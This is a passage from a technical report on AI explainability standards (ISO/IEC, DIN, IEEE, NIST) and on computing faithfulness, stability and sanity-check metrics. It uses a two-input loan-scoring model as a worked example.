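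Suppose the model refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode and gave no weight to the two late payments. If two late payments are sufficient grounds for a refusal, a letter that mentions only them gives a justification, so it counts as an explanation under the specification. A faithfulness metric would rightly give the letter a very low score, but the specification's definition of an explanation does not require faithfulness.

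This would cause problems in Europe. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data, and a justification need not give one. A loan officer who has to interpret the output correctly under Article 14 would face the same problem. The European Commission says harmonised standards should build on international ones only if these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, and it forbids definitions that contradict the Act's objectives. A European committee could still borrow much of the specification's vocabulary, but it would have to require rationales for these duties.

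Rationales are also insufficient. A rationale has to identify only "one or more causes", so a truthful letter could name a debt that added one percentage point and omit the postcode that added fifteen. An assessor who checked only that the letter gave a rationale would pass it, but a metric that compares the whole table with the model would expose the omission.

The specification also defines behavioural accuracy, which looks like a metric. It is the "adequacy between the outcomes to which the explanation leads" and the decisions the system actually makes. For example, a model might refuse 20 of 100 applicants, all because of their postcode, while the explanation is that it refuses anyone with two or more late payments. If 18 of the 20 refused applicants and 4 of the 80 accepted ones have such a record, the explanation leads to the model's actual decision for 94 of the 100 applicants. Its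 behavioural accuracy is high even though it gives the wrong reason for the refusals.

The measure is even less informative for a table of contributions. In the loan example, anyone who adds up the table gets 31% and correctly concludes that the bank refused the loan. The sum would be the same if the table had attributed 9 points to debt that were really due to the postcode. Readers can infer the right decision from any table that adds up to the model's estimate, so this kind of test could not be used to distinguish a faithful table from an unfaithful one.

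Behavioural accuracy is more useful for explanations that people apply to new cases. If a loan officer studies a description of the model and then predicts its decisions for fifty new applicants, the number of correct predictions gives some indication of how well the officer understands the model. The specification has a related term, simulatability, for people's ability to work through the information in their heads and arrive at the output. But the definition of behavioural accuracy gives no formula or sample size and does not specify whether a person or a program should draw the conclusion from the explanation, so two laboratories could both follow it and run quite different tests.

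The ISO/IEC document treats explanations as something to be tested. Its chapter on the life cycle of an AI system has a clause of about two pages on evaluating the "explainability component", the part of the system that produces explanations, and a separate clause on how explanations can help in evaluating the system itself. This distinction is useful for auditors, who might otherwise accept an explanation as evidence about the model before anyone has tested the explanation. But the document offers guidance rather than requirements, so an auditor could not fail a provider for leaving out the evaluation.

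### When the simpler explanation is less faithful

ISO/IEC write in the specification that an explanation can "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to a system's inner workings, which bears directly on faithfulness scores. They observe that a developer wants to know about those inner workings, whereas an end user, such as someone applying for a loan, is better served by things they can understand and control. When several paths lead from the input to the output, an explanation can serve the end user by picking out those that the user can influence.

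This makes sense for advice. An applicant who wants a loan next year can pay off some debt but cannot change their age, so a letter about the debt is more helpful than one about age. But it is a poor guide for someone who wants to contest the refusal. If age or postcode counted heavily, the applicant may need to know that, and a letter limited to things the applicant can control would leave it out.

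The remark also makes it harder to use one faithfulness threshold for every explanation a system produces. A short letter to an applicant leaves out most of what is in a developer's report, so a metric that rewards completeness would score it lower. But if letters had a lower threshold, a supplier could leave out the postcode and still pass.

Some of the specification's objectives have little to do with faithfulness. According to ISO/IEC, people who use an AI system typically want an explanation to reassure them that its decisions are appropriate, and often want to be able to justify their own actions to others. A loan officer may want both. But under the AI Act, overseers should guard against relying on the system too much, and an officer looking for reassurance may be satisfied by an explanation that hides a mistake.

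### Lists of what to disclose

ISO and IEC distinguish transparency from explainability. They define transparency as communicating appropriate information about a system, such as its features, limitations and design choices, to the people concerned. Their transparency standard, ISO/IEC 12792, is a taxonomy that classifies and describes the information different readers may need. CEN and CENELEC have adopted it as a European standard, and the German version appeared in July 2026 as DIN's *Informationstechnologie* (2026). The standard is meant to help people describe a system in consistent terms, so they can use it to report a metric, but it doesn't set a passing score.

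The Joint Research Centre thought the taxonomy, then unpublished, could be a solid foundation for the European transparency standard, with concrete requirements added. That would be efficient, but it poses a risk to explanation quality. A standard built on a list of disclosures makes it easy to check whether the supplier has stated how its tables are produced and what their limits are. Checking whether the tables are faithful could then be left to the standard on human oversight, whose clause on interpretation tools is about a page long.

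DIN has published two documents of its own on the subject. DIN SPEC 92001-3 (2023) gives guidance on promoting explainability throughout an AI system's life. *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (DIN SPEC 91528, 2026) sets out a series of questions about what information to provide, why, how and at what stage, and who should provide it to whom. It applies these questions to Article 13 of the AI Act and to examples such as a dermatology app, and it includes model cards for companies to fill in. An annex discusses transparency and explainability as ways of reducing risk. None of the document's headings is about measuring explanations.

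According to DIN, the newer document is free and was developed through the PAS procedure, which is quicker than the one for full standards and lets a temporary group of interested parties write the text without full consensus. A supplier of loan software could use the document to decide that loan officers need a table with every refusal, but would need another source for a way to test the table. Both DIN documents give guidance, and neither has the legal effect of a harmonised standard.

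### Levels instead of scores

IEEE 7001-2021, the IEEE's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the public, accident investigators and the bodies that certify safety. For users, the lower levels call for documentation and training material. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief, immediate explanation. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

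An assessor can check these requirements. The loan software would reach level 3 for users if the officer could call up a reason for each refusal, and level 4 if the officer could halve the debt figure and see what the model would decide. But the levels describe what a system can offer, and an assessor establishes a level by confirming that the function exists. Software that gave a prompt, clear and false reason for every refusal could look as good as software that gave the true one. The level 4 function is harder to fake, because a tester can compare its predictions with what the model does.

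The IEEE has also published IEEE 2894-2024, a guide to the architecture of explainable AI. IEEE guides suggest approaches without making firm recommendations, so this one can't serve as the basis for a pass-or-fail audit. A more ambitious IEEE project, P2976, aims to define the mandatory and optional requirements for a system to be recognised as explainable. Such a standard would have to specify whether an unfaithful explanation would meet its requirements.

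### NIST and explanation accuracy

NIST has been the clearest of these bodies about faithfulness as a goal. Phillips, Hahn, Fontana and colleagues (2021) set out four principles in its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also known as NISTIR 8312:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
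- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Explanation accuracy is the same property as faithfulness. The letter that justified a refusal by citing late payments the model had ignored would satisfy the ISO/IEC definition of an explanation but fail this principle. Phillips and colleagues also separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. They wrote that measures of decision accuracy were well established, while researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy, and their report leaves the choice of metric open. They add that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to some readers, and that a short one may suit those readers better but lose detail, so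 different audiences may call for different measures.

The report applies the same principles to people and finds that they often give inaccurate accounts of how they reached their decisions. This matters for anyone who would set a pass mark by comparison with a human expert. A loan officer can always give a reason for turning down an application, but it may be no more faithful than the software's table. It is also harder to test, because an assessor can run the model again with half the debt, but an officer asked to reconsider the altered application would remember the original.

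NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, is voluntary advice for organisations that build or use AI. It lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. One of its recommended outcomes, Measure 2.9, is that "the AI model is explained, validated, and documented" and that people interpret its output in context. The framework recommends measurement but names no metric for explanations, and it recommends that organisations document the risks and characteristics they will not or cannot measure. A bank could follow it by recording that it found no adequate way to score its tables, which may be more honest than reporting a number it does not trust.

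In 2025 NIST began a pilot project on "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it develops with public comments and then hands to a standards organisation as a starting point. The first topics included the documentation of AI models and datasets, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems. A documentation standard could eventually specify how to report scores on explanation metrics, and a testing standard could specify how to choose and validate the metrics. But a zero draft imposes no requirements, and the organisation that receives it may rewrite it.

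NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with companies on testing advanced AI, has concentrated on what models can do. Its January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, gives advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Some of that advice also applies to explanation metrics, since a faithfulness score depends on the test cases and settings, and readers need to know both. But the recommended practices are for measuring performance on tasks, so an auditor who wanted to check an explanation of a frontier model's behaviour would have to find a metric in the research literature.

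## How are faithfulness, stability and sanity checks computed?

Most explanation metrics in the research literature are small experiments. The tester changes the input or the model and records what happens to the output or the explanation.

### A model with two inputs

The calculations are easiest to follow on a model simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a lender's risk score is f = 3a + 2b, where a is the number of late payments and b is the applicant's debt in tens of thousands of euros. A higher score means a riskier applicant. An applicant with one late payment and €20,000 of debt has a = 1 and b = 2, so the score is 7.

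Explanation A multiplies each of the model's weights by the applicant's value for that feature. This gives 3 points to the late payment (a) and 4 to the debt (b), so it ranks b first. Explanation B lists only the weights, which are 3 for late payments and 2 for debt, so it ranks a first.

Both explanations are correct. A gives how much of this applicant's score came from each input, and B gives how much one more late payment, or another €10,000 of debt, would add to the score. A person reading a refusal letter would probably take the numbers in A's sense. Each metric relies on a particular meaning for the numbers, so an explanation can score badly just because the tester assumed the wrong one.

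### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced deletion and insertion as automatic tests for explanations of image classifiers. A deletion test needs the model, one input, the explanation's ranking of the features and a baseline, which is the value the tester puts in place of a feature to "remove" it. The tester then follows four steps:

1. Record the model's output for the original input.
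2. Replace the top-ranked feature with its baseline and record the output again.
3. Continue down the ranking until every feature is at its baseline.
4. Plot the output against the fraction of features removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area is good because the output should fall early if the top-ranked features are the important ones.

Take zero as the baseline for both inputs, meaning no late payments and no debt. Following explanation A, the tester removes the debt first, and the score goes from 7 to 3 and then to 0. Following explanation B, the tester removes the late payment first, and the score goes from 7 to 4 and then to 0. Each removal covers half the horizontal axis. The trapezoid rule, which uses the average of the outputs at the two ends of each step, gives:

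Area for A = ½ × (7 + 3)/2 + ½ × (3 + 0)/2 = 3.25

Area for B = ½ × (7 + 4)/2 + ½ × (4 + 0)/2 = 3.75

Lower is better, so A does better than B. But an auditor who saw only the 3.75 could not tell that it was the worst possible result. Two features allow only two rankings, and choosing between them at random would give 3.5 on average. The score also depends on which output the tester uses for each step. If the tester used the output at the start of each step instead of the average, A would score 5, and with the output at the end it would score 1.5. A would still beat B, but with a pass mark of 4, A would fail if the tester used the starting output and pass under the other two rules.

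In the insertion test, the tester instead starts with every feature at its baseline and restores them in ranked order, and a larger area is better. A scores 3.75 and B scores 3.25. For a plain weighted sum like this one, the deletion and insertion areas add up to 7 for any ranking, so the insertion test adds no information. The two tests can disagree when inputs interact. If a model gave a high score only to people with both late payments and large debts, removing either feature would lower the score at once, but restoring only one would not raise it.

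The choice of baseline is harder for real data. Petsiuk and colleagues found that revealing part of a photograph on a plain canvas could create false evidence. For example, the classifier might classify an oval patch as a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image and insertion from an arbitrary one. This holds for the first few steps, but by the end of a deletion curve the image is just as artificial.

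A lender's data has the same problem. Zero is a natural baseline for late payments but a strange one for age, and the choice of baseline can change which explanation scores best. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the deletion test to explanations of a model's uncertainty. For tabular data, it replaces each feature by conditional resampling, which draws a value that is plausible given the rest of the record, instead of using a fixed value. The result varies from draw to draw, so the tester has to decide how many draws to average.

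Even with a sensible baseline, removing features one by one can produce applicants unlike any in the training data, such as someone with no income and a large mortgage. The output may then change because the model has never seen such a case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester masks the top-ranked features throughout the data, trains a new model and checks whether accuracy falls further than it does after random masking. The survey considers this one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, though it takes a lot of computation because each level of masking requires a new model. ROAR evaluates an explanation method over a whole dataset, so an auditor can't use it to check whether one applicant's table is right.

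Some explanations give reasons without numbers, as refusal letters often do. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses two metrics for such explanations, both first developed for text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the tester removes the stated reasons, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only the stated reasons, and lower is better. With the zero baseline, a letter that mentions only the debt scores 4 for comprehensiveness and 3 for sufficiency. A letter that mentions only the late payment scores 3 and 4, which is worse on both.

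### Checking the sizes of the attributions

Deletion uses only the order of the features. A table that gave 400 points to the debt and 1 to the late payment would score the same 3.25 as explanation A. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define a score that also takes account of relative sizes, usually called faithfulness correlation. The tester chooses a subset size and a baseline. For each subset S of that size, the tester adds up the attributions of the features in S, then sets those features to the baseline and records how far the output drops. The score is the correlation between the two quantities:

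Faithfulness correlation = corr( sum of φᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

Here x is the input and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 1 is best.

With subsets of one feature, the drops in the example are 3 for the late payment and 4 for the debt. Explanation A's attributions are also 3 and 4, so it scores 1. Explanation B's are 3 and 2, which fall as the drops rise, so it scores −1. The scores are this far apart because the example has only two features. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the correlation can only be 1 or −1, or undefined if the two drops or the two attributions are equal. With subsets of two features, there would be only one point, so no correlation could be calculated.

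A model with twelve features has 220 subsets of three, and a tester could try them all. An image has too many for that, so Bhatt and colleagues sample subsets at random and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate. The score also ignores overall scale. A table of 30 and 40 points would get a perfect 1, although it would badly mislead an applicant whose total score is 7.

Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, penalises errors of scale. The tester draws a random perturbation I, which is a list of amounts to subtract from the features, and compares the change that the explanation predicts with the change that occurs:

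Infidelity = average over I of [ I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

The term I·φ multiplies each feature's attribution by the amount subtracted from that feature and adds up the results. Zero is a perfect score, and there is no upper limit.

Suppose the tester removes either the late payment or the whole debt, with equal probability. The true drops are 3 and 4. Explanation B predicts 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 2 = 4, so its infidelity is a perfect 0, even though it did worse than A on deletion. Explanation A predicts 3 × 1 = 3 and 4 × 2 = 8. The second prediction is wrong by 4, so A's infidelity, the average squared error, is 8.

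The reversal occurs because the formula treats an attribution as a rate per unit of the feature, while A's numbers are totals. For explanations given as totals, Yeh and colleagues have the tester simply add up the attributions of the altered features, which gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 2. They advise comparing the two kinds of explanation separately. An auditor would learn very little from "infidelity: 0" in a technical file unless the provider also stated which version it had used.

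The choice of perturbations matters just as much. Yeh and colleagues prove that several attribution methods each achieve the lowest possible infidelity under a particular choice. If the tester makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best explanation is the gradient, which is the model's rate of change for each feature. If the tester switches off random groups of features with certain weights, the best explanation comes from Shapley values, the basis of the popular SHAP method. Shapley values divide the output among the features by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations of the others. A committee that fixed the perturbations would therefore largely determine which method scores best.

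Infidelity is also measured in squared units of the model's output, so scores for different models are hard to compare. In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, the same gradient-based method had an average infidelity of 15.99 on one set of images and 0.25 on another. A single pass mark for all lenders would require rescaling the scores first.

There is some evidence that low infidelity helps people. Yeh and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely either on a picture or on the caption beside it, and asked 16 people to work out which from the explanations. Participants were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with three common methods. This was a favourable case because the perturbations removed either the picture or the caption, the same distinction participants had to make. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation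 Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, got a less encouraging result with ordinary tabular data. They deliberately damaged explanations to test which metrics would detect the damage, and infidelity did not reliably score an intact explanation above a shuffled one.

### Measuring stability

Yeh and colleagues also define maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation that a small change in the input can produce. The tester chooses a radius r, generates inputs y within that distance of x, runs the explanation method on each and keeps the biggest difference:

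Maximum sensitivity = largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ for ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars stand for distance, and φ(x) is the whole table for input x. Lower means more stable.

The local Lipschitz estimate, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divides by how far the input moved:

Local Lipschitz estimate = largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ for ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

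Explanation A's entries are 3a and 2b. With a radius of 0.1, raising a from 1 to 1.1 increases the first entry from 3 to 3.3, and no other change of that size alters A more. A's maximum sensitivity is therefore 0.3, and its Lipschitz estimate is 0.3/0.1 = 3. Explanation B lists the same two weights for everyone, so it scores 0 on both measures.

However, an explanation can be too stable. Explanation A moved by 0.3 because the applicant's score moved by 0.3, and an explanation of contributions that did not change would have been wrong. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that no single value is ideal and use the estimate only to compare methods. They suggest that an engineer debugging a model may want an explanation that reflects all its quirks, while someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs one at least as stable as the model.

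The worrying cases are those where the explanation changes but the model's output barely does. In one of their examples, an image classifier gave two almost indistinguishable photographs of a dog probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 for the same breed, but the explanations were strikingly different.

For loan data, the tester also has to define a small change. The number of late payments can't rise from 1 to 1.1, and the distance between two applicants depends on whether debt is measured in euros or tens of thousands of euros. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola offer a second version that compares x only with real records nearby. They used it on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records with categorical features, and looked for neighbours among the roughly 600 records in their test set. Bhatt and colleagues also use real records, but count only neighbours for which the model gives the same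 output. Both versions avoid impossible applicants, but neither can be computed for an unusual applicant who has no neighbours.

Both formulas take a maximum, but a tester can only report the largest change found. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed their search 200 evaluations for most methods, but only 40 for SHAP and LIME because those were slower. A less thorough search tends to find smaller changes, which gives a better score, so the search budget is an essential part of the test.

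Methods that rely on random sampling produce different tables even when the input stays the same. Schiller and colleagues measure this variation separately by running the method several times on one input with different random seeds and comparing the results. Without this check, a laboratory could mistake sampling noise for a reaction to a change in the input.

### Scrambling the model

A stable explanation may be stable because it has little to do with the model. In 2018 Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a way to find out. Saliency maps are attributions for images, usually shown as highlighted pixels. In the parameter randomisation test, the tester computes the explanation for the trained model, replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers, computes the explanation again and measures how similar the two are:

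Randomisation score = ρ( explanation of the trained model , explanation of the randomised model )

Here ρ is a similarity measure, such as the correlation between the two feature rankings. A low score is good because an explanation that depends on what the model has learned should change once that learning is removed.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks in two ways. In the cascading version, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked back until the whole network was random. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They also devised a data randomisation test, in which the tester trains a second model on the same inputs with shuffled labels and compares the two models' explanations.

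Some popular methods failed this check. Maps from guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and keeps only the positive signals, hardly changed as the network lost everything it had learned, although maps from plain gradients did. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model. The filter's outline of a bird can look like a convincing explanation because a person would expect a classifier to use those edges.

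In the loan example, suppose the random weights are 5 and 1. Explanation A changes from 3 and 4 to 5 and 2, so the late payment replaces the debt as the main reason. But if the random weights were 1 and 4, A would become 1 and 8, the debt would still come first, and the rank correlation would be 1. A's method would then appear to fail by chance. With a short table, the tester needs to repeat the scrambling many times and average the results.

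Large input values can also mislead the tester. If the lender recorded the debt as 20,000 instead of 2, almost any random weight would make the debt's contribution very large, and A would still rank it first. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar effect in methods that multiply the input by the gradient. The outline of the bird remained visible after they randomised much of the network, because the outline came from the input image.

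### Repairs to the randomisation test

The 2018 test became influential enough to affect which explanation methods researchers accept, and later work found faults in it. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, summarise three:

- **Preparation of the maps.** The original test rescaled each map by its largest and smallest values, which vary almost arbitrarily between methods. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so a feature that switches from raising the risk to lowering it can look unchanged. When Yeh and colleagues ran the test on plain gradients, the correlation was 0.17 with the signs and 0.57 without them.
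- **Order of the layers.** Starting at the output leaves the earlier layers intact, and strong signals from those layers still pass through the random ones. A faithful explanation may then change only a little, and rightly so.
- **Measure of similarity.** Noise lowers the similarity between any two maps, so a noisy method can get a good score without being sensitive to the model.

Hedström and colleagues offer two revisions. The smooth version makes N slightly noisy copies of the input, averages their explanations for each model and only then compares the averages. It also starts from the layers nearest the input:

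Smooth score = ρ( average of N explanations of the trained model , average of N explanations of the randomised model )

The recommended value is N = 50, because results changed little beyond that. Low scores are still good. Gradient-based methods' results worsened the most under this version, which supports the suspicion that noise had made their earlier results look better.

The efficient version dispenses with similarity. It randomises the whole model and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

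Efficient score = ( ξ(randomised) − ξ(trained) ) / ξ(trained)

The complexity ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values. The tester sorts the values into B bins, calculates the share pᵢ in each bin and computes ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. An explanation of a random model is expected to have higher entropy than an explanation of the trained model, so a positive score is good.

The efficient version is quick because it needs only two explanations, but it doesn't suit a loan table well. A histogram records how many values fall in each bin, but not which features they belong to. If scrambling the model swapped the attributions of the debt and the late payment, the entropy would stay the same and the score would be 0, even though the main reason had changed. A dozen features also give a much rougher histogram than the thousands of pixels in an image.

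Hedström and colleagues then tested how reliable the three versions were by adding small and large disturbances and checking whether the scores responded appropriately. One of the revisions was the most reliable in all 16 combinations of dataset, model and group of explanation methods, though often by a small margin, and the highest reliability score was 0.74 out of 1. The rankings of explanation methods also changed considerably. Under the efficient version, guided backpropagation, the best-known method to fail in 2018, moved ahead of the gradient-based methods.

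Other researchers have questioned whether passing or failing is a property of the explanation method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed in its experiments, which used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results depend on how the tester draws the random weights, although Adebayo and colleagues had tried two ways and got the same results. An auditor should therefore run the check on the provider's own model rather than rely on a list of methods that passed in someone else's experiment.

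### The explanation that never changes

Software could give every applicant the same table, with 3 points for late payments and 4 for debt, regardless of the applicant's record or the model. This table happens to match explanation A for the applicant in the example. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation like this gets the best possible score on maximum sensitivity. The table below compares the constant explanation with A, B and a "swapped" explanation, which calculates the same contributions as A but attaches each to the wrong feature.

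| Explanation | Late payment | Debt | Deletion area (lower is better) | Maximum sensitivity, r = 0.1 (lower is better) | Changes when the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: contributions | 3 | 4 | 3.25 | 0.3 | Yes |
| B: weights | 3 | 2 | 3.75 | 0 | Yes |
| Constant | 3 | 4 | 3.25 | 0 | No |
| Swapped | 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.3 | Yes |

The constant explanation does at least as well as every other one on deletion and stability. Here it fails only the randomisation test, because its table stays the same when the tester scrambles the weights. Testing a second applicant would also help. An applicant with two late payments and €10,000 of debt scores 8. The constant table still ranks debt first and gets a deletion area of 5, while the correct ranking would get 3.

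The swapped explanation, by contrast, depends fully on the model's weights, so it passes the randomisation test, but it gives the wrong main reason and gets the worst possible deletion score. A table of random numbers would also pass, because the numbers change every time. Sarpong and Commey describe the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient. There are good grounds for rejecting an explanation method that fails them, but passing rules out only one fault, and the method's faithfulness still has to be established by other means.

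### Software and settings

Few testers would program these metrics from scratch. According to Schiller and colleagues, the open-source library Quantus offers more than 30 of them. They also mention two alternatives, OpenXAI and Ablation, and cite a comparison of such toolkits against twelve desirable properties of explanations. Quantus covered six, more than any other toolkit in the comparison. Hedström and colleagues have added both revisions of the randomisation test to Quantus. A related library, MetaQuantus, runs the kind of reliability check that they applied to the three versions of the test.

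Shared software removes many programming errors, but the tester still has to choose the settings. Two laboratories could both truthfully report a deletion score from the same library and have used different baselines. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions mean something only in relation to the assumptions behind them, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. A checklist would let an auditor see what a provider had chosen. For two laboratories to get the same score, a written test method would have to make the choices in advance:

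| Metric | Settings to fix |
|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Baseline; features removed per step; whether to rank by signed or absolute attribution; rule for the area |
| Faithfulness correlation | Baseline; subset size; number of subsets |
| Infidelity | Type and size of perturbations; number of draws; whether attributions are totals or rates; any rescaling |
| Maximum sensitivity and local Lipschitz estimate | Units of each feature; measure of distance; radius; invented or real neighbours; search method and budget |
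| Parameter randomisation | Layers and their order; source of the random weights; number of repeats; treatment of signs; measure of similarity; N or B for the revised versions; cut-off for a pass |

For every metric, the method would have to specify which applicants to test and how many, whether to report the average or the worst result, which random seeds and software version to use, and which of the model's outputs to record. The choice of output matters because a lender's model may produce both a probability of default and the log-odds it is computed from, and a change that looks large in one can look small in the other.

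Laboratories could check part of this by running the deletion test on the two-input loan model, whose correct scores are known, much as American helmet laboratories use the metal sphere. A laboratory that did not get 3.25 for explanation A and 3.75 for explanation B would know that its set-up differed from the written method.

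## Do the metrics agree with each other and with users' needs?

Changing a single setting can reverse a metric's ranking of two explanations. In the two-input credit model, whose score is f = 3a + 2b, explanation A (the contributions) beat explanation B (the weights) on the deletion test with zero as the baseline for both inputs. A scored 3.25 and B scored 3.75, and lower is better. Suppose the tester instead uses as the baseline the average applicant, who has no late payments and €15,000 of debt (a = 0, b = 1.5). Following A, the tester replaces the debt first, and the model's score falls from 7 to 6 and then to 3. Following B, the tester replaces the late payment first, and the score falls from 7 to 4 and then to 3. B now wins because its first replacement lowers the score more.

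Area for A = ½ × (7 + 6)/2 + ½ × (6 + 3)/2 = 5.5

Area for B = ½ × (7 + 4)/2 + ½ × (4 + 3)/2 = 4.5

Lower scores are better, so B now ranks higher, although the model, the applicant and both explanations have not changed. The ranking switches when the baseline debt passes €5,000.

Both baselines are defensible. A baseline of zero is suitable for explaining where all 7 points came from, and 4 of them came from the debt. To explain why this person scored worse than others, it makes sense to use the average applicant as the baseline. The applicant's debt is only €5,000 above the average, which adds 1 point, while the late payment adds 3.

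### The search for a neutral baseline

The reversal does not depend on the numbers in this example. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, analyse deletion for any model that is a plain weighted sum. With a baseline of zero, the best possible ranking orders the inputs by weight times value, as explanation A does. Several well-known attribution methods produce this ranking, including integrated gradients and occlusion. If the tester instead disturbs each input with random noise of the same size, the best order depends only on the weights. According to the paper, methods that list weights, as explanation B does, then score best.

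The published proof of that last result has a sign error. The noise lies between 0 and 1, so adding it raises the score of a model with positive weights, and ranking by weight then gives the worst deletion area. In the credit example, adding noise that averages 0.5 gives A an area of 8.125 and B 8.375. Subtracting it gives A 5.875 and B 5.625, as the paper describes. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on the applicant's values under one baseline but not under the other.

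Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. They removed pixels in various ways, known as baselines, such as painting them a single colour, adding noise or shuffling them. The methods' ranking on the deletion metric changed greatly with the baseline. Their ranking on the insertion metric was much steadier across 11 baselines, so insertion might seem the better candidate for a standard.

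However, the insertion ranking is steady for a poor reason. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the baseline, which is unlike the classifier's training images, and about 80% of the insertion score accumulates on such unfamiliar images. Whatever the baseline, the methods that score well are those that quickly make the image resemble the training images again. Deletion scores accumulate mostly on images close to ordinary ones. Two laboratories would therefore agree more often on the insertion ranking, but they would largely be measuring how the classifier responds to unfamiliar images.

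None of the usual baselines removed information well while keeping the images familiar. The classifier often made confident predictions even from images containing only the baseline. Filling the gap with realistic content does not solve the problem either. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a tool that fills in the missing background will paint more snow. Loan data could have the same problem if a model uses postcode as a stand-in for income. A tester who replaces the postcode with one plausible for the applicant's income puts much of the same information back, so the postcode looks less important than it is.

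The paper proposes generating a separate baseline image for each model, designed so that the model's last layer receives no signal. These baselines gave a better compromise than the usual ones. If conformity assessment required this method, though, two providers' scores would be computed from different baselines, and the tester would need access to the model's internals, which a notified body gets only as a last resort.

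Another proposed fix is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, in the hope that the baseline's effects cancel out. Earlier researchers found that this combined score gave more stable rankings. But when Picard and colleagues tested it with 12 methods and 10 baselines, some of which removed more information, the rankings still changed with the baseline.

### How closely the metrics agree

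In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where researchers check whether two tests of the same trait rank people similarly. They used one image classifier, 10,000 small photographs, four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the model. They scored each explanation with a version of the deletion test and with a faithfulness score that changes one pixel at a time. Across the photographs, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.34 for one gradient method to 0.00 for SHAP, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

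Even different versions of the deletion test did not produce closely matching scores. When the tester replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour in one run and random colours in another, the two sets of scores correlated at between 0.57 and 0.77. Reversing the order, so that the least relevant pixels were removed first, changed the results more. Removing the pixels that a good explanation ranks as least relevant should barely change the output. The edge detector got the best score on this version.

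Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each metric ranked the attribution methods in the same order from one photograph to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The average scores were very precise because there were so many photographs, but they were a poor guide to which method would score best on the next photograph. A lender's supplier could establish that its method scores best on average without knowing whether the refused applicant's table is any good. The study covers only one model and one task, and its results illustrate what can go wrong.

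Barr and colleagues documented similar conflicts in a 2023 workshop paper, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*. Shanklin and colleagues cite it for the finding that an explanation can score as faithful on one metric and unfaithful on another.

Some metrics agree almost perfectly, mainly because they measure nearly the same thing. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and three dummy methods, such as a random map, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They counted two metrics as potentially redundant if they put about 95% of the pairs of methods in the same order. Maximum and average sensitivity met this standard on one collection of photographs and narrowly missed it on another. Sparseness and complexity met it on both. Despite their opposite names, these two metrics both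 measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features.

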